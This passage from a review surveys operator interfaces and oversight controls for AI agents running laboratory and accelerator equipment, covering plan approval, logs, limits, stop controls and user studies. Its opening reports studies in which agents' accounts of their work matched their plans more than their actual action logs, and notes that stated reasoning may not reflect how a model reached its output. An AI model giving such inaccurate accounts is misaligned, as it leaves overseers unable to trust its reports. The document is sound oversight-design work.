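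Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the actions implied by each report with the plan and the log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report matched the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The result held after they controlled for the lengths of the report, plan and log. Part of it may still come from the measurement method, because a log with few types of action would match both the plan and the report poorly. They do not claim that the agents intended to mislead anyone.

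*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for problems that led developers to object. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. This does not necessarily mean that inaccurate reports became more common. The method also misses any false report that the developer believed.

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, but reviewers cannot rely on this text to show how a model reached its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies in which the stated reasoning could differ from the process that produced the answer. A reviewer may still learn something useful from it, such as that the model assumed a cooling load of 70%. But if no such assumption appears, the reviewer cannot conclude that the model made none. Users may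 also see very little of the reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its typical length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had shortened it.

### Showing the log and the limits beside the account

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that interfaces show an agent's report as one of three records, alongside the plan and the log. The software that runs the agent writes the log, so the agent cannot reword it. They also suggest marking any claim about results that has no matching check in the log. For the example vessel, the screen could show "cooling confirmed adequate" beside the note "no coolant reading since 14:05". If the interface also listed the enforced limits, the reviewer could see what the agent could not have done, whatever it reported.

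The full record of an agent's actions is hard to review because it is long. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had access to the full record and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers in the final test. Putting a long log beside a short report would probably have little effect if reviewers kept reading the report instead. The display has to point out specific mismatches between the plan and the actions, such as a planned step with no matching action or a command that doesn't correspond to any planned step.

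Ordinary software can check some of an agent's claims against its logs without using another language model. In the coding sessions, fixed rules settled 45% of these comparisons, mostly by looking for the name of a file or command. A laboratory could make more comparisons possible by requiring the agent to name the instrument, vessel and time of each reading it relies on. The screen could then label any claim the software could not match as "unchecked" instead of giving it a green tick.

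A log can also mislead a reviewer if it records only commands, because it doesn't show whether they were carried out. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. Even an accurate log may only confirm that the agent followed a mistaken plan. If the language model has confused two reagents, bottle 7 can appear in the plan, the log and the report even though it holds the wrong reagent. To catch that error, the reviewer needs a separate source of information, such as a barcode scan that shows what the bottle contains.

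## What descriptions of laboratory and accelerator interfaces report

Several research facilities already let language-model agents plan work on real equipment, and the systems' developers have described what operators see, approve and stop. These descriptions are evidence of what an interface contains, but not of whether operators understand it. They are weaker evidence of what an interface lacks, because a paper may not mention everything the software does.

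### Approving a plan before it runs

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-ray and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software behind an AI assistant in the accelerator's control room. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and the software writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. The plan states how each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If plan review is switched on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

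The plan hides most of the control system, which has more than 10,000 channels for readings and settings. An operator can ask for the vertical beam size without knowing which channel reports it. But if the software picked the wrong channel, a plan worded like the operator's request would still look correct. Showing the channel's name beside the plain description would give an experienced operator a chance to notice the mistake.

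In the paper's main example, the request concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electron beam emit X-rays. Operators can adjust the gap between the rows, and the request was to find out whether doing so changes the size of the beam. The software worked through five stages:

1. Find the channels for the gaps and the beam size.
2. Retrieve three days of gap readings from the archive.
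3. Write and run code that finds the smallest and largest gap.
4. Write a script that contains those values, and use it to sweep each gap from largest to smallest and back.
5. Plot beam size against gap.

The request specified 30 gap settings, a five-second wait after each change and five measurements at each setting, taken at five per second. Sweeping the gap in both directions therefore requires about 60 settings per device and takes about six minutes, plus the time the magnets take to move. In the plan, all of this is one step. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would have needed a couple of hours to prepare the same measurement.

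When the operator first sees the plan, the software has not yet looked up the smallest and largest gaps, so the operator can approve the method but not the numbers. All machine-control steps also need approval, and the software can pause to show the code, which by then contains the numbers. This second approval matters more for safety. A faulty reading in the archive could set one end of the sweep, and the operator would have to spot one wrong number in a script. The software also enforces operating boundaries, so the operator is not the only safeguard.

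The approval screen shows the plan or code as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that is easier for programs to read than for people. A line showing the proposed range beside the permitted range would be easier to check.

Operators can type short commands during a session to change how much they review, and one of these commands turns on plan review. An operator who takes over a session therefore needs to see whether plan review is on. After an error, the software may retry a step or write a new plan. The paper does not state whether an operator has to approve the new plan.

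According to *Safe-SDL*, Osprey's plans also include explicit safety assessments with confidence metrics. The November 2025 text of the Osprey paper describes neither the assessments nor the metrics. A September 2026 account of Osprey by staff at another accelerator mentions checks on commands and limits but no confidence metrics. Other versions of the software may include confidence metrics, but these descriptions are not evidence that operators have used them.

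### Tools that match the operator's task

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is an account from the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, which has tried agents on several instruments. It recommends giving agents tools that perform a whole task. An agent that needs an image should call one tool with the location and scan settings, rather than move motors, operate a shutter and read a detector through separate calls. Commands for individual devices remain available as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup.

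This advice about what an agent can call also affects what an operator has to approve. If engineers have already tested the sequence of movements, the operator needs to check only that the tool suits the purpose and that its settings are right. Low-level commands become exceptions that the interface can mark, so a command to raise the interlock temperature in the example vessel would stand out.

The facility's accelerator team uses Osprey in this way. The control system has a few million channels, and the agent mostly reads from them. To measure beam quality in the injector, the agent chooses the configuration for an existing scan routine, runs it and returns the results with plots. At the Advanced Light Source, a language model wrote the sweep script, so a reviewer would have to read new code. Du and colleagues consider an existing routine more robust where one is available, although Osprey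 also lets agents write control logic.

Even a single tool call can be hard to judge. At one of the facility's X-ray microscopes, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a diagonal boundary visible in earlier images. The agent fitted the line

y = −2045 − 0.58x

to the boundary and requested a scan at x = 1000, y = −2624. Anyone can confirm that this point lies almost exactly on the line, but the coordinates do not show whether the agent fitted the line to the right boundary. A marker on the image would.

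### Deciding which actions need confirmation

Du and colleagues recommend that agent software offer a confirmation mode for actions that change an instrument's state, may affect stored data or cannot be undone. Requiring confirmation for every motor movement could cause the approval fatigue seen with Claude Code. Elsewhere they require confirmation only for "consequential or irreversible" instrument actions, which is more practical. Tools that perform a whole task also help, because one confirmation can cover a complete scan.

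They also want each approval to specify its target, the proposed change and the conditions under which it remains valid. Software should check those conditions again just before execution. For the example vessel, an operator could approve the 10% rise in dosing on condition that cooling stays below 85% of capacity. If cooling were at 92% when the software checked, it would refuse the step.

An approval screen protects equipment only if every command has to pass through it. BAIT MCP, a server that connects agents to instruments at the facility, acts immediately when an agent sets a device or runs a procedure. It leaves approval to the operator's agent software, and Du and colleagues warn that agent software without an approval step will move hardware without review. The server blocks device changes while its own queue is running a procedure, but it cannot detect a person or program that sends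 commands by another route.

B-PILOT, an interface under development for some of the same facility's instruments, puts an agent in a chat panel inside an ordinary control screen. The agent drafts commands, and the user reviews them before adding them to the queue or running them. The panel and the screen draw on the same record of the instrument's state, so a user can check the agent's statements against the screen. The screen also works without the agent, so operators can still control the instrument in a familiar way if the language model is unavailable.

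### Asking an operator for help

In a laboratory that runs for months, operators are needed not only to review an agent's plan but also when equipment jams or supplies run out. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots make and test inorganic powders. The laboratory had processed about 3,500 samples in a year and a half.

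Its dashboard shows experiments, samples, tasks and devices. An experiment's progress bar is blue while its tasks run normally, green when they have all finished, and red if any has had an error. A single task called "Heating" covers opening the furnace, loading the samples with a robot arm and running a temperature programme. The laboratory's programmers write a short message explaining what each task is doing.

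The paper's description of the dashboard does not include temperatures or distances to limits, though the software logs furnace temperatures to a database that researchers can consult later. A blue bar therefore has the same weakness as the example vessel's single green light, because it can stay blue while a reading moves closer to its limit.

Some of the displayed state does not come from sensors. Seven of A-Lab's 28 devices, including four manual furnaces, have no connection to hardware and exist in the software to track things such as sample positions and supplies. If someone moves a sample without recording it, the dashboard could be wrong even if no instrument has failed.

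When a task needs a person, such as after a robot arm fails to pick up a sample, the software sends a notification that describes the problem and lists possible responses. The operator does the necessary work and selects a response, which determines how the program continues. Fei and colleagues intend this to let people who don't know the laboratory well share the maintenance.

A list of responses works best for problems that the programmers anticipated. The paper's figures for three common tasks are consistent with this:

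| Task | Runs | Error routines that ask for operator input | Runs with an error | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering powder | 2,818 | 15 | 4.19% | 0.99% |
| X-ray diffraction | 2,658 | 11 | 4.74% | 1.20% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 2 | 4.96% | 4.22% |

Errors were about equally common in all three tasks. About three-quarters of the affected powder and diffraction runs recovered, compared with 15% of the affected heating runs. Heating had the fewest prepared routines, but its faults may also be harder to fix.

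Across all seven types of task, about 280 of 8,888 runs had an error, which is roughly one error every two days. The software also prompts operators to store finished samples, and it ran that task 2,574 times. If both kinds of message arrive in one list, routine requests could outnumber errors by about nine to one, and operators would need a way to see the errors first.

### Pausing and cancelling

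The pause and cancel controls on the AlabOS dashboard do less than their names might suggest. Pausing a device keeps the software from assigning it to tasks, so that someone can do maintenance. Cancelling a task that has not started removes it immediately, but cancelling a running task raises an error in its program, which then determines how to stop without interrupting the robots abruptly. This makes sense if a robot arm is holding a hot sample. The operator still needs to know which movements will happen before the task stops and how long they will take, and the laboratory needs a separate emergency stop.

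Du and colleagues add that software should not report a cancellation as complete until it has confirmation. A screen could first show "cancellation requested" and later "stopped, confirmed by flow sensor". The light at Three Mile Island indicated only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

A missing reply is also ambiguous. If an agent sends a command to add 5 ml of reagent and gets no reply, the pump may still have received the command. Sending it again could bring the total to 10 ml. Du and colleagues recommend checking with the service that executes commands before repeating one. An operator needs the same information before pressing a button a second time.

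### A panel for Safe-SDL's transaction protocol

The protocol in *Safe-SDL* treats each physical operation like a database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. It has six phases, and a failure in testing or execution aborts the operation. The paper does not describe an operator panel for these phases, so the last column below is an inference, using the example vessel:

| Phase | What the software does | What a panel could show (inferred) |
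|---|---|---|
| Request | Records the change the planner wants and its reasoning | "Raise dosing by 10% to finish by 17:00. Assumes cooling at 70%." |
| Lock | Reserves the equipment and takes a snapshot of sensor readings | "Pump and vessel reserved. Cooling measured at 92%." |
| Simulate | Predicts the whole path to the new state | Cooling load rising to 101%, with its uncertainty |
| Test | Compares the prediction with the limits | "Refused: needs 1% more cooling than the jacket can supply." |
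| Execute | Sends the command and monitors the sensors | Requested and measured dosing rates; predicted and measured temperatures |
| Confirm | Checks the result against the target and releases the equipment | "Dosing up 5%, confirmed by flow sensor. Cooling steady at 97%." |

The last two rows assume that the planner tried again with a 5% increase.

The six phases do not include human approval. It probably fits best between testing and execution, when the operator can see the fresh readings and the simulated result. Osprey's plan review comes earlier, before the software has gathered that information. With later approval, the equipment stays reserved and the snapshot goes out of date while the operator reads, so the software would have to take new readings before acting. The reservation must never prevent an operator from stopping the pump.

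*Safe-SDL* also gives an example in which a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature of 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this plan. An operator who saw only the second plan would not know about the dangerous first one. A panel could keep rejected requests visible, because several in a row might mean that the planner is using wrong assumptions about the reaction.

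The comparison with databases does not hold when an operation fails halfway. The protocol calls for "appropriate rollback", but while software can restore the old dosing rate, it cannot remove reagent already in the vessel. A panel that displayed only "rolled back" could hide a remaining hazard. The panel should list what the software has reversed and what is still in the vessel.

### Six levels of autonomy

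How much of this an operator has to read depends on how independently the laboratory works. *Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy. The right-hand column is again an inference:

| Level | Division of work | What the panel would most need to show (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People control everything and AI advises | The state of the process |
| 1, assisted | A person approves each step | The next step and its predicted effect |
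| 2, human on the loop | AI acts while a person monitors continuously | The current action, the margins and a stop control |
| 3, bounded autonomy | AI acts within strict limits while a person stands by | The nearest limit and the time left to respond |
| 4, supervised autonomy | AI works for long periods with occasional checks | Changes and refused actions since the last check |
| 5, full autonomy | AI works independently | Not applicable, because the paper considers this level unachievable at present |

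A system moves from level 2 to level 3 after completing "typically hundreds" of operations without incident. This standard is modest, because a system with a true incident rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 operations without an incident.

The system automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy after an incident or an exceeded limit. If this happens overnight, the morning operator may think the laboratory is acting alone when it is waiting for approval. The panel therefore has to show the current level, when it changed and why.

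### Records for reconstructing a run

An operator who finds a problem in the morning also needs a record of the night's events. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record with six types of event: proposal, safety decision, dispatch, acknowledgement, completion and compensation (corrective action after a failure). Each event links to the events that led to it. The record also distinguishes a command that has entered a device's queue from one whose completion condition the device has met.

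The minimum record includes the exact command, the device's raw reply, the reason for each safety decision and any operator override. It also includes the units, calibration version and time of each sensor reading, and flags readings that are missing or out of date. From this record, an investigator could tell whether the planner proposed the wrong step, the safety check blocked a good one, or the equipment failed.

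The record also needs to account for differences between clocks. Suppose a pump stops at 14:05:00, but its clock is three seconds fast and records 14:05:03. If a thermometer with an accurate clock records a temperature rise at 14:05:01, the rise appears first in the log even though the pump stopped first. Zhang and colleagues would record the clock offset and the links between events so that an investigator could recover the true order.

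The proposed safety monitor also works during the run. It puts temperature, contact force and robot clearance on a common scale, calculates the smallest margin, and reports whether the underlying data are valid. Missing or outdated safety data block further actions. A panel built on this monitor would show "margin unknown" instead of an old value that looks safe. The design also includes a confidence score that could trigger a request for human confirmation, but nobody has yet trained the model that would produce the score.

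The group has built control software that stores commands and device events, but has only proposed the linked record. The paper shares a corresponding author with *Safe-SDL*, so the two are not independent support for the same approach.

VERID, a Google system, has helped an operator find a fault. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes how it keeps a software model of the laboratory and simulates each block of commands before the robot runs it. In one case, it rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. During a run, it aligns video, snapshots of the model and a line-by-line log of commands to one clock.

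In the first case study, an agent tried to halve the concentration of dyes in each of 11 steps. For most of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At 1.45-fold per step, the total dilution would be about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. The operator compared the side-view video with the log and the shape of the wells, and found two causes. Pipetting at the bottom of the wells left dense dye there, and some tips pressed against the floor and became partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye 1.92- to 1.99-fold.

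The software model tracked liquid volumes but not these effects, so its output for the wells could look correct while the dye concentrations were wrong. A display should therefore label modelled values and let operators compare them with measurements. The case shows that synchronised video can help an operator diagnose a fault, but Delley and colleagues did not compare operators with and without the video. They also used only dyes and water, and a chemical fault may not be visible on video.

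### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or safely stop it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most self-driving laboratories in the EU will probably fall outside Article 14, because running experiments is not a listed use and the Act exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. That exemption may not cover a controller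 that a company also sells for manufacturing.

### How the interfaces compare

The table summarises what the builders describe or propose. The entries for the Advanced Photon Source are recommendations, except the uncertainty display, which comes from its software for analysing X-ray absorption data.

| System | State | Plan | Limits | Uncertainty | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Readings on request, progress and results | Every step and its dependencies | Enforced by software; no display described | None described | Reject a step before it runs; no control described for stopping a sweep |
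| Advanced Photon Source | Observations with source, time and coverage | Whole-task calls with their settings | Enforced below the agent | Error ranges on fitted values in data analysis | Immediate override; confirmed cancellation |
| AlabOS | Sample positions, task and device status | Running and queued tasks | None described on the dashboard | None described | Cancel a task; pause a device for maintenance |
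| *Safe-SDL* protocol | Sensor snapshot before each operation | Requested change and simulated path | Checked before execution | Range of simulated outcomes | Refusal before execution; automatic abort during it |
| Proposed event record | Readings marked as valid, missing or outdated | Proposed actions and their causes | Smallest scaled margin | Planned confidence score | Blocked actions and safe abort |
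| VERID | Modelled contents, with video | Simulated blocks of commands | Volume and geometry checks | Comparison of model, video and measurements | Refusal before execution |

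## What trials in working laboratories found

Four groups have run campaigns or user studies on real laboratory equipment. Between them, they measured the quality of the scientific results, how often software checks blocked a request, how quickly people finished a task and how easy people found the interface to use. None of their papers reports testing whether people understood the state of the equipment or could predict its next action.

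The other measures cannot replace that test, because an agent can find the best reaction conditions even when the researcher misreads the numbers on the screen.

### One approval for a whole campaign

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, let an agent choose measurements for a chemistry experiment. The experiment tested which of six oxidants produced the most of a particular dye molecule, and at what strength. People prepared 28 small wells on one plate by hand, 24 for the six oxidants at four strengths each and four for controls. The agent then decided which well's contents to inject next into an instrument that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its components.

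Before the campaign, the agent turned the researcher's request into an approval card listing the objective, the wells the agent could use, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections. The researcher could approve or deny the card, and also had to switch on a separate control called "Agent execution". After that, the agent needed no further permission, but software enforced the approved limits by checking every submission against them.

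The agent wrote the objective on the card from the researcher's message. If the agent had dropped a condition, the card could still have read well. Showing the original message beside the agent's version would make an omission easier to spot.

The card also did not show which well the next injection would come from, only which wells it could come from. That is acceptable for this experiment, because an injection uses only 0.2 microlitres and measuring one well does not affect another. A list of allowed steps would not be enough for the example vessel, where the cooling check must come before dosing is increased.

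### The project room

The researcher supervised the campaign from a "project room", a web page with a chat window on one side and a set of tabs on the other. Its main displays were:

- **Header:** the "Agent execution" switch, the emergency stop, the injections used and remaining, the wells finished, in progress or failed, and the instrument's current activity, such as "A4 running on instrument · 12 m".
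- **Plate tab:** a map of the wells, coloured by status, with each result added as it arrived.
- **Loop tab:** a ring showing whether the instrument was running, the agent was analysing a result or the agent was choosing the next well.
- **Instrument tab:** the condition of each module, live sensor readings, solvent and waste levels, and the queue of runs.
- **Tool Usage tab:** every request the agent made, with its input and output.

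The design avoids some weaknesses of the interfaces described earlier. The instrument's status comes from the instrument itself, so it changes to "Busy" even when someone starts a run in the manufacturer's software. The ring uses data from the queue and the saved records, not the agent's account of its work. Liu and colleagues found the ring the quickest way to see where an injection was, but they built the display, and a new user might disagree.

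At the end of the campaign, two wells, B2 and C4, had given no usable data, and the researcher asked the agent to queue both again. The agent resubmitted B2, but the instrument's software rejected the run because someone was using the instrument directly. The log contains no further injection of C4. A researcher who remembered asking for both might have assumed that both were waiting. A list of unfulfilled requests would have prevented this, because a map of the wells shows which wells failed but not whether anyone has asked to repeat them.

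### What the log recorded

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason for refusal | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had enabled the agent |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions submitting runs at once |
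| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs in the queue |

The software refused 12 of 465 tool calls, or about 2.6%, but most tool calls only read or analyse data. Ten of the refusals were for attempts to submit a well, and the agent submitted 31 injections successfully. If each refusal was a separate attempt, the software refused about a quarter of the agent's submissions. The agent responded sensibly to the case in the first row, posting its request in the room so that the researcher could review it and enable execution.

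This is good evidence that the checks worked for ordinary conflicts over a shared instrument. The log contained no dangerous requests, so it provides little evidence of how the checks would handle them. Liu and colleagues point out that the checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The log cannot show whether the researcher was watching the header, working on something else or asleep. It is therefore evidence that the agent could continue without help, but not that anyone was supervising it.

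The campaign gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and potassium permanganate produced far more of the dye than any other oxidant. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a separate analysis of the same measurements in the manufacturer's software ranked the same well first. The results for three of the other oxidants were too close to rank reliably. These findings support the agent's analysis, but they do not show whether the room helped the researcher, because they did not depend on the researcher opening it.

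### A limit changed outside the interface

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well, and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system.

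The approval card still showed the old limit of 20 injections after the change, so a colleague who read it would have expected the agent to stop at 20. Nothing went wrong, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used exactly 20 injections.

The same gap would be more serious in the example vessel. If someone raised the interlock from 70 °C to 78 °C by editing a settings file, no approval screen could show the change. People will need to change limits during long campaigns, so the interface must let them do so. An amendment card could show the old and new values, the reason and the person responsible. The header could also compare the limit in force with the last one a person approved, which would reveal changes made without the card.

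A larger budget may also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues tested how well the agent chose wells when injections were scarce by running 23 simulated campaigns. Each time the agent selected a well, a simulated instrument returned the measurement they had already collected for it. The agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 5, found the best well in every campaign with a budget of eight or more injections. It typically measured that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

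With a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent instead worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. This was a single run, so it may not be typical. If it is, a researcher who approves a large budget is also choosing a slower search, and would not know that from seeing only the number 28. If the card also stated the planned approach, such as "measure every well in order", the researcher could ask for a different one.

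### An emergency stop that leaves a run going

The room gave the researcher two ways to stop the agent besides switching off "Agent execution". The "Stop" control cancels what the agent is doing. The emergency stop, labelled "E-STOP", withdraws the agent's permission to act, refuses new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases it. Neither control interrupts an injection already running on the instrument.

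Letting the current run finish is reasonable for this instrument, since a run takes only minutes and finishing it does no obvious harm. But the name "emergency stop" could mislead operators, because on most laboratory and factory machines an emergency stop halts the equipment. Someone who sees a leak may press this one expecting the pumps to stop. A label such as "Block new runs" would describe the effect better, and the instrument's own stop control should appear beside it.

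A designer also has to decide what happens to runs already in the queue when someone presses the button. The queue holds 20 runs, and the simulated campaigns allowed 15 minutes for each, so an instrument that worked through a full queue would keep running for five hours. The screen should therefore show what will continue and for how long.

Nobody used either control during the campaign, so there is no evidence about how well they work or what researchers expect them to do. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign in which work pauses for a human decision when a set condition is met.

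### An advisor that watches the algorithm

*Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI advisor" that researchers tried at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It displays the progress of an experiment in Polybot, a robotic laboratory that makes and tests electronic materials. Polybot's algorithms choose each experiment. The advisor monitors how well the algorithms are doing and reports to the researchers, who decide whether to change anything.

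The team used it to study a plastic that conducts both electrons and ions. Polybot varied conditions such as the temperature and speed at which it deposited the material, then built transistors and measured their performance. Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes how the advisor sent patterns and trends to the researchers over a live stream, and two occasions on which they acted on them:

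| What the advisor reported | What the researchers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements were getting smaller, and another algorithm might do better | Switched to the suggested algorithm | Performance improved significantly |
| Deposition speed contributed most to the gains | Widened the range of speeds to explore | Performance improved further |

The study took 64 experiments, although more than 4,300 combinations of conditions were possible. UChicago PME's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* reports that the resulting material performed 150% better than material made by the previous leading technique.

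This comparison does not isolate the advisor's effect, because the team did not run Polybot again from the same starting point without the advisor. The original algorithm might have recovered with a few more trials, and any good search algorithm tries only a small share of the possible combinations.

The second intervention comes closer than the first to being evidence of understanding, because the researchers had to decide what a finding about the experiment implied before they widened the range of speeds. Switching algorithms only required them to accept a suggestion. But they belonged to the team that developed the advisor, so they already knew what its graphs meant. Another Argonne page, *AI/AE accelerates electronic polymer discovery*, credits the approach with reducing cognitive bias, but establishing that would require comparing researchers' decisions with and without the advisor.

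The advisor also reported on the search but not on the equipment. If a partly blocked nozzle made each new film worse, the results would stop improving, and a display of trends could lead researchers to change the algorithm instead of cleaning the nozzle. A laboratory would need to show the equipment's condition alongside the search's progress.

Henry Chan, one of the researchers, described the interaction as "mostly one-way". The advisor supplies information, and people may or may not act on it. The team hopes later versions will learn from what researchers do. That could make the advice more useful, but the same graph might then lead to different advice from one month to the next.

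### Recovering from a fault by remote control

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* tests whether people can steer a robot arm to fix problems that approving a plan cannot fix, such as a dropped vial. The operator watches video from a camera on the arm's wrist and moves the arm by pushing, tilting and twisting the knob of a 3D mouse.

In the first experiment, six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to deal with three staged faults: a vial transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They used two versions of the controls, one in which the knob controlled all six directions of movement and one in which separate keys controlled two of the rotations.

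Moving those rotations to separate keys cut the time for a successful recovery by an average of 25.6 seconds (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 36.6 seconds). The success rate rose from 70.5% to 80.4%. With about 43 attempts per version, that increase is roughly four extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, eight people each made 12 attempts to line up the camera with a marker while avoiding obstacles. Fewer than half of the first two attempts succeeded. The operators said they had concentrated on speed and avoiding collisions, but most failures happened because they overextended the arm or moved it into a singularity, a position where it cannot move in some direction no matter how its joints turn. By the sixth attempt, everyone succeeded.

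This is the closest any of the four studies comes to showing what operators failed to understand. Operators watched for collisions because the camera showed the objects around the gripper, but it could not show how close the arm was to the end of its reach. They had to learn about that danger by failing, which would be expensive in a laboratory full of glassware.

The researchers later calculated that danger from the recordings. One of their measures is

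ω = √det(J J<sup>T</sup>)

where J is a table of numbers that relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the gripper. As the arm approaches a singularity, ω falls towards zero. Another measure is the smallest distance between parts of the arm that are not neighbours, which warns that the arm may hit itself. Both are safety margins, and software could display them during the task, although nobody has yet tested whether that would reduce the number of failures.

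Before the seventh attempt, the operators watched demonstrations of two paths. In the last six attempts, they alternated between the paths, trying to copy each three times. One path went almost directly to the target. The other was twice as long but broke the movement into simpler stages and first lifted the arm clear of the vial holder. Operators took about 40 seconds less when copying the longer path than they had without guidance. But they had already practised six times by then, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than the demonstration.

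They did not follow the longer path closely either. It measured 755 mm, while their own paths averaged 373 mm. They seem to have learned something about how the arm moves and then taken a shortcut. Skipping the detour would be fine if its only purpose were to teach them, but this detour also reduced the risk of a collision. A guidance display should therefore mark which parts of a path are for safety.

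The participants also knew from the start that they had a fault to fix, whereas a real operator must first find out what has gone wrong. The operator must also hand control back to the automation afterwards, and if they have put the dropped vial in a different slot, the laboratory's software may still list it in the old one. The study measured neither stage, though a mistake in either could undo a successful rescue.

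### What a usability score measures

*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes software that lets users build an experiment from coloured blocks on a screen, as in the programming language Scratch. A language model can also write the sequence of blocks from a plain-language request. Users can inspect and change the blocks before ordinary software runs them, and the screen highlights the block in progress.

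The same software can let the language model call each laboratory tool directly, asking the user to approve every call. The difference between the two methods is large. One of the test workflows mixes three dyes in 12 cycles to match a target colour. Each cycle needs 12 robot commands and one colour measurement. With an initial move to the home position, that makes

12 × 13 + 1 = 157 calls.

Written as a workflow, the experiment takes about 20 blocks, because one "repeat" block covers all the cycles. The blocks also show the user the whole plan. As Yoshikawa and Tamura note, a person who approves commands one by one never sees that plan, and may approve 157 commands that are each sensible but add up to the wrong experiment.

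The blocks don't show the amounts of dye, because an algorithm chooses them during the run. The user therefore approves the method before the numbers are set, as with Osprey's first plan. Yoshikawa and Tamura add that blocks become cumbersome in long or complicated workflows.

Twenty-one school students tried the interface at a science museum in Tokyo. After a 20-minute session, they filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score was 71.8 (standard deviation 11.6), slightly above the usual average of 68. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 66.5 to 77, so the interface may be no easier to use than average. The least favourable answers suggested that some students felt they needed technical help and had a lot to learn first.

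The questionnaire measures how easy people think a system is to use. A student can find the blocks easy to drag without knowing what the robot will do when the blocks run. One cycle of the experiment takes about 12 minutes, so the students also had little time to see how a result changed the next step. A better test would show them a workflow with a mistake, such as a missing wash between dyes, and count how many noticed it.

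Yoshikawa and Tamura also tested whether language models could write correct workflows. Two commercial models and some of the six run locally succeeded on all ten tasks. The test covered only the software, and no person reviewed a plan.

### How a laboratory could test understanding

A laboratory with detailed logs could measure understanding without much extra equipment. Take the researcher in Toronto who returned after more than eight hours. Someone could let them look at the project room for 30 seconds, hide the screen and ask one question for each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

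| Level | Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which wells have failed? | The campaign record |
| Comprehension | Did they fail because of the reaction or because of the sample transfer? | The measurements, checked by a chemist |
| Projection | Which well will the agent inject next? | The agent's next submission |

The laboratory could repeat this with several researchers and two versions of the header to find out which version kept people better informed. The trials should include moments when the display does not match the equipment, or when the software has just refused a request, because a misunderstanding does the most damage then.

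A wrong answer to the last question does not mean that the display is poor if the agent might choose any of five wells. The test could instead ask what the agent will not do, or when it will stop. In the Toronto campaign, "How many injections can the agent still make?" would have been a revealing question after the limit changed from 20 to 30.
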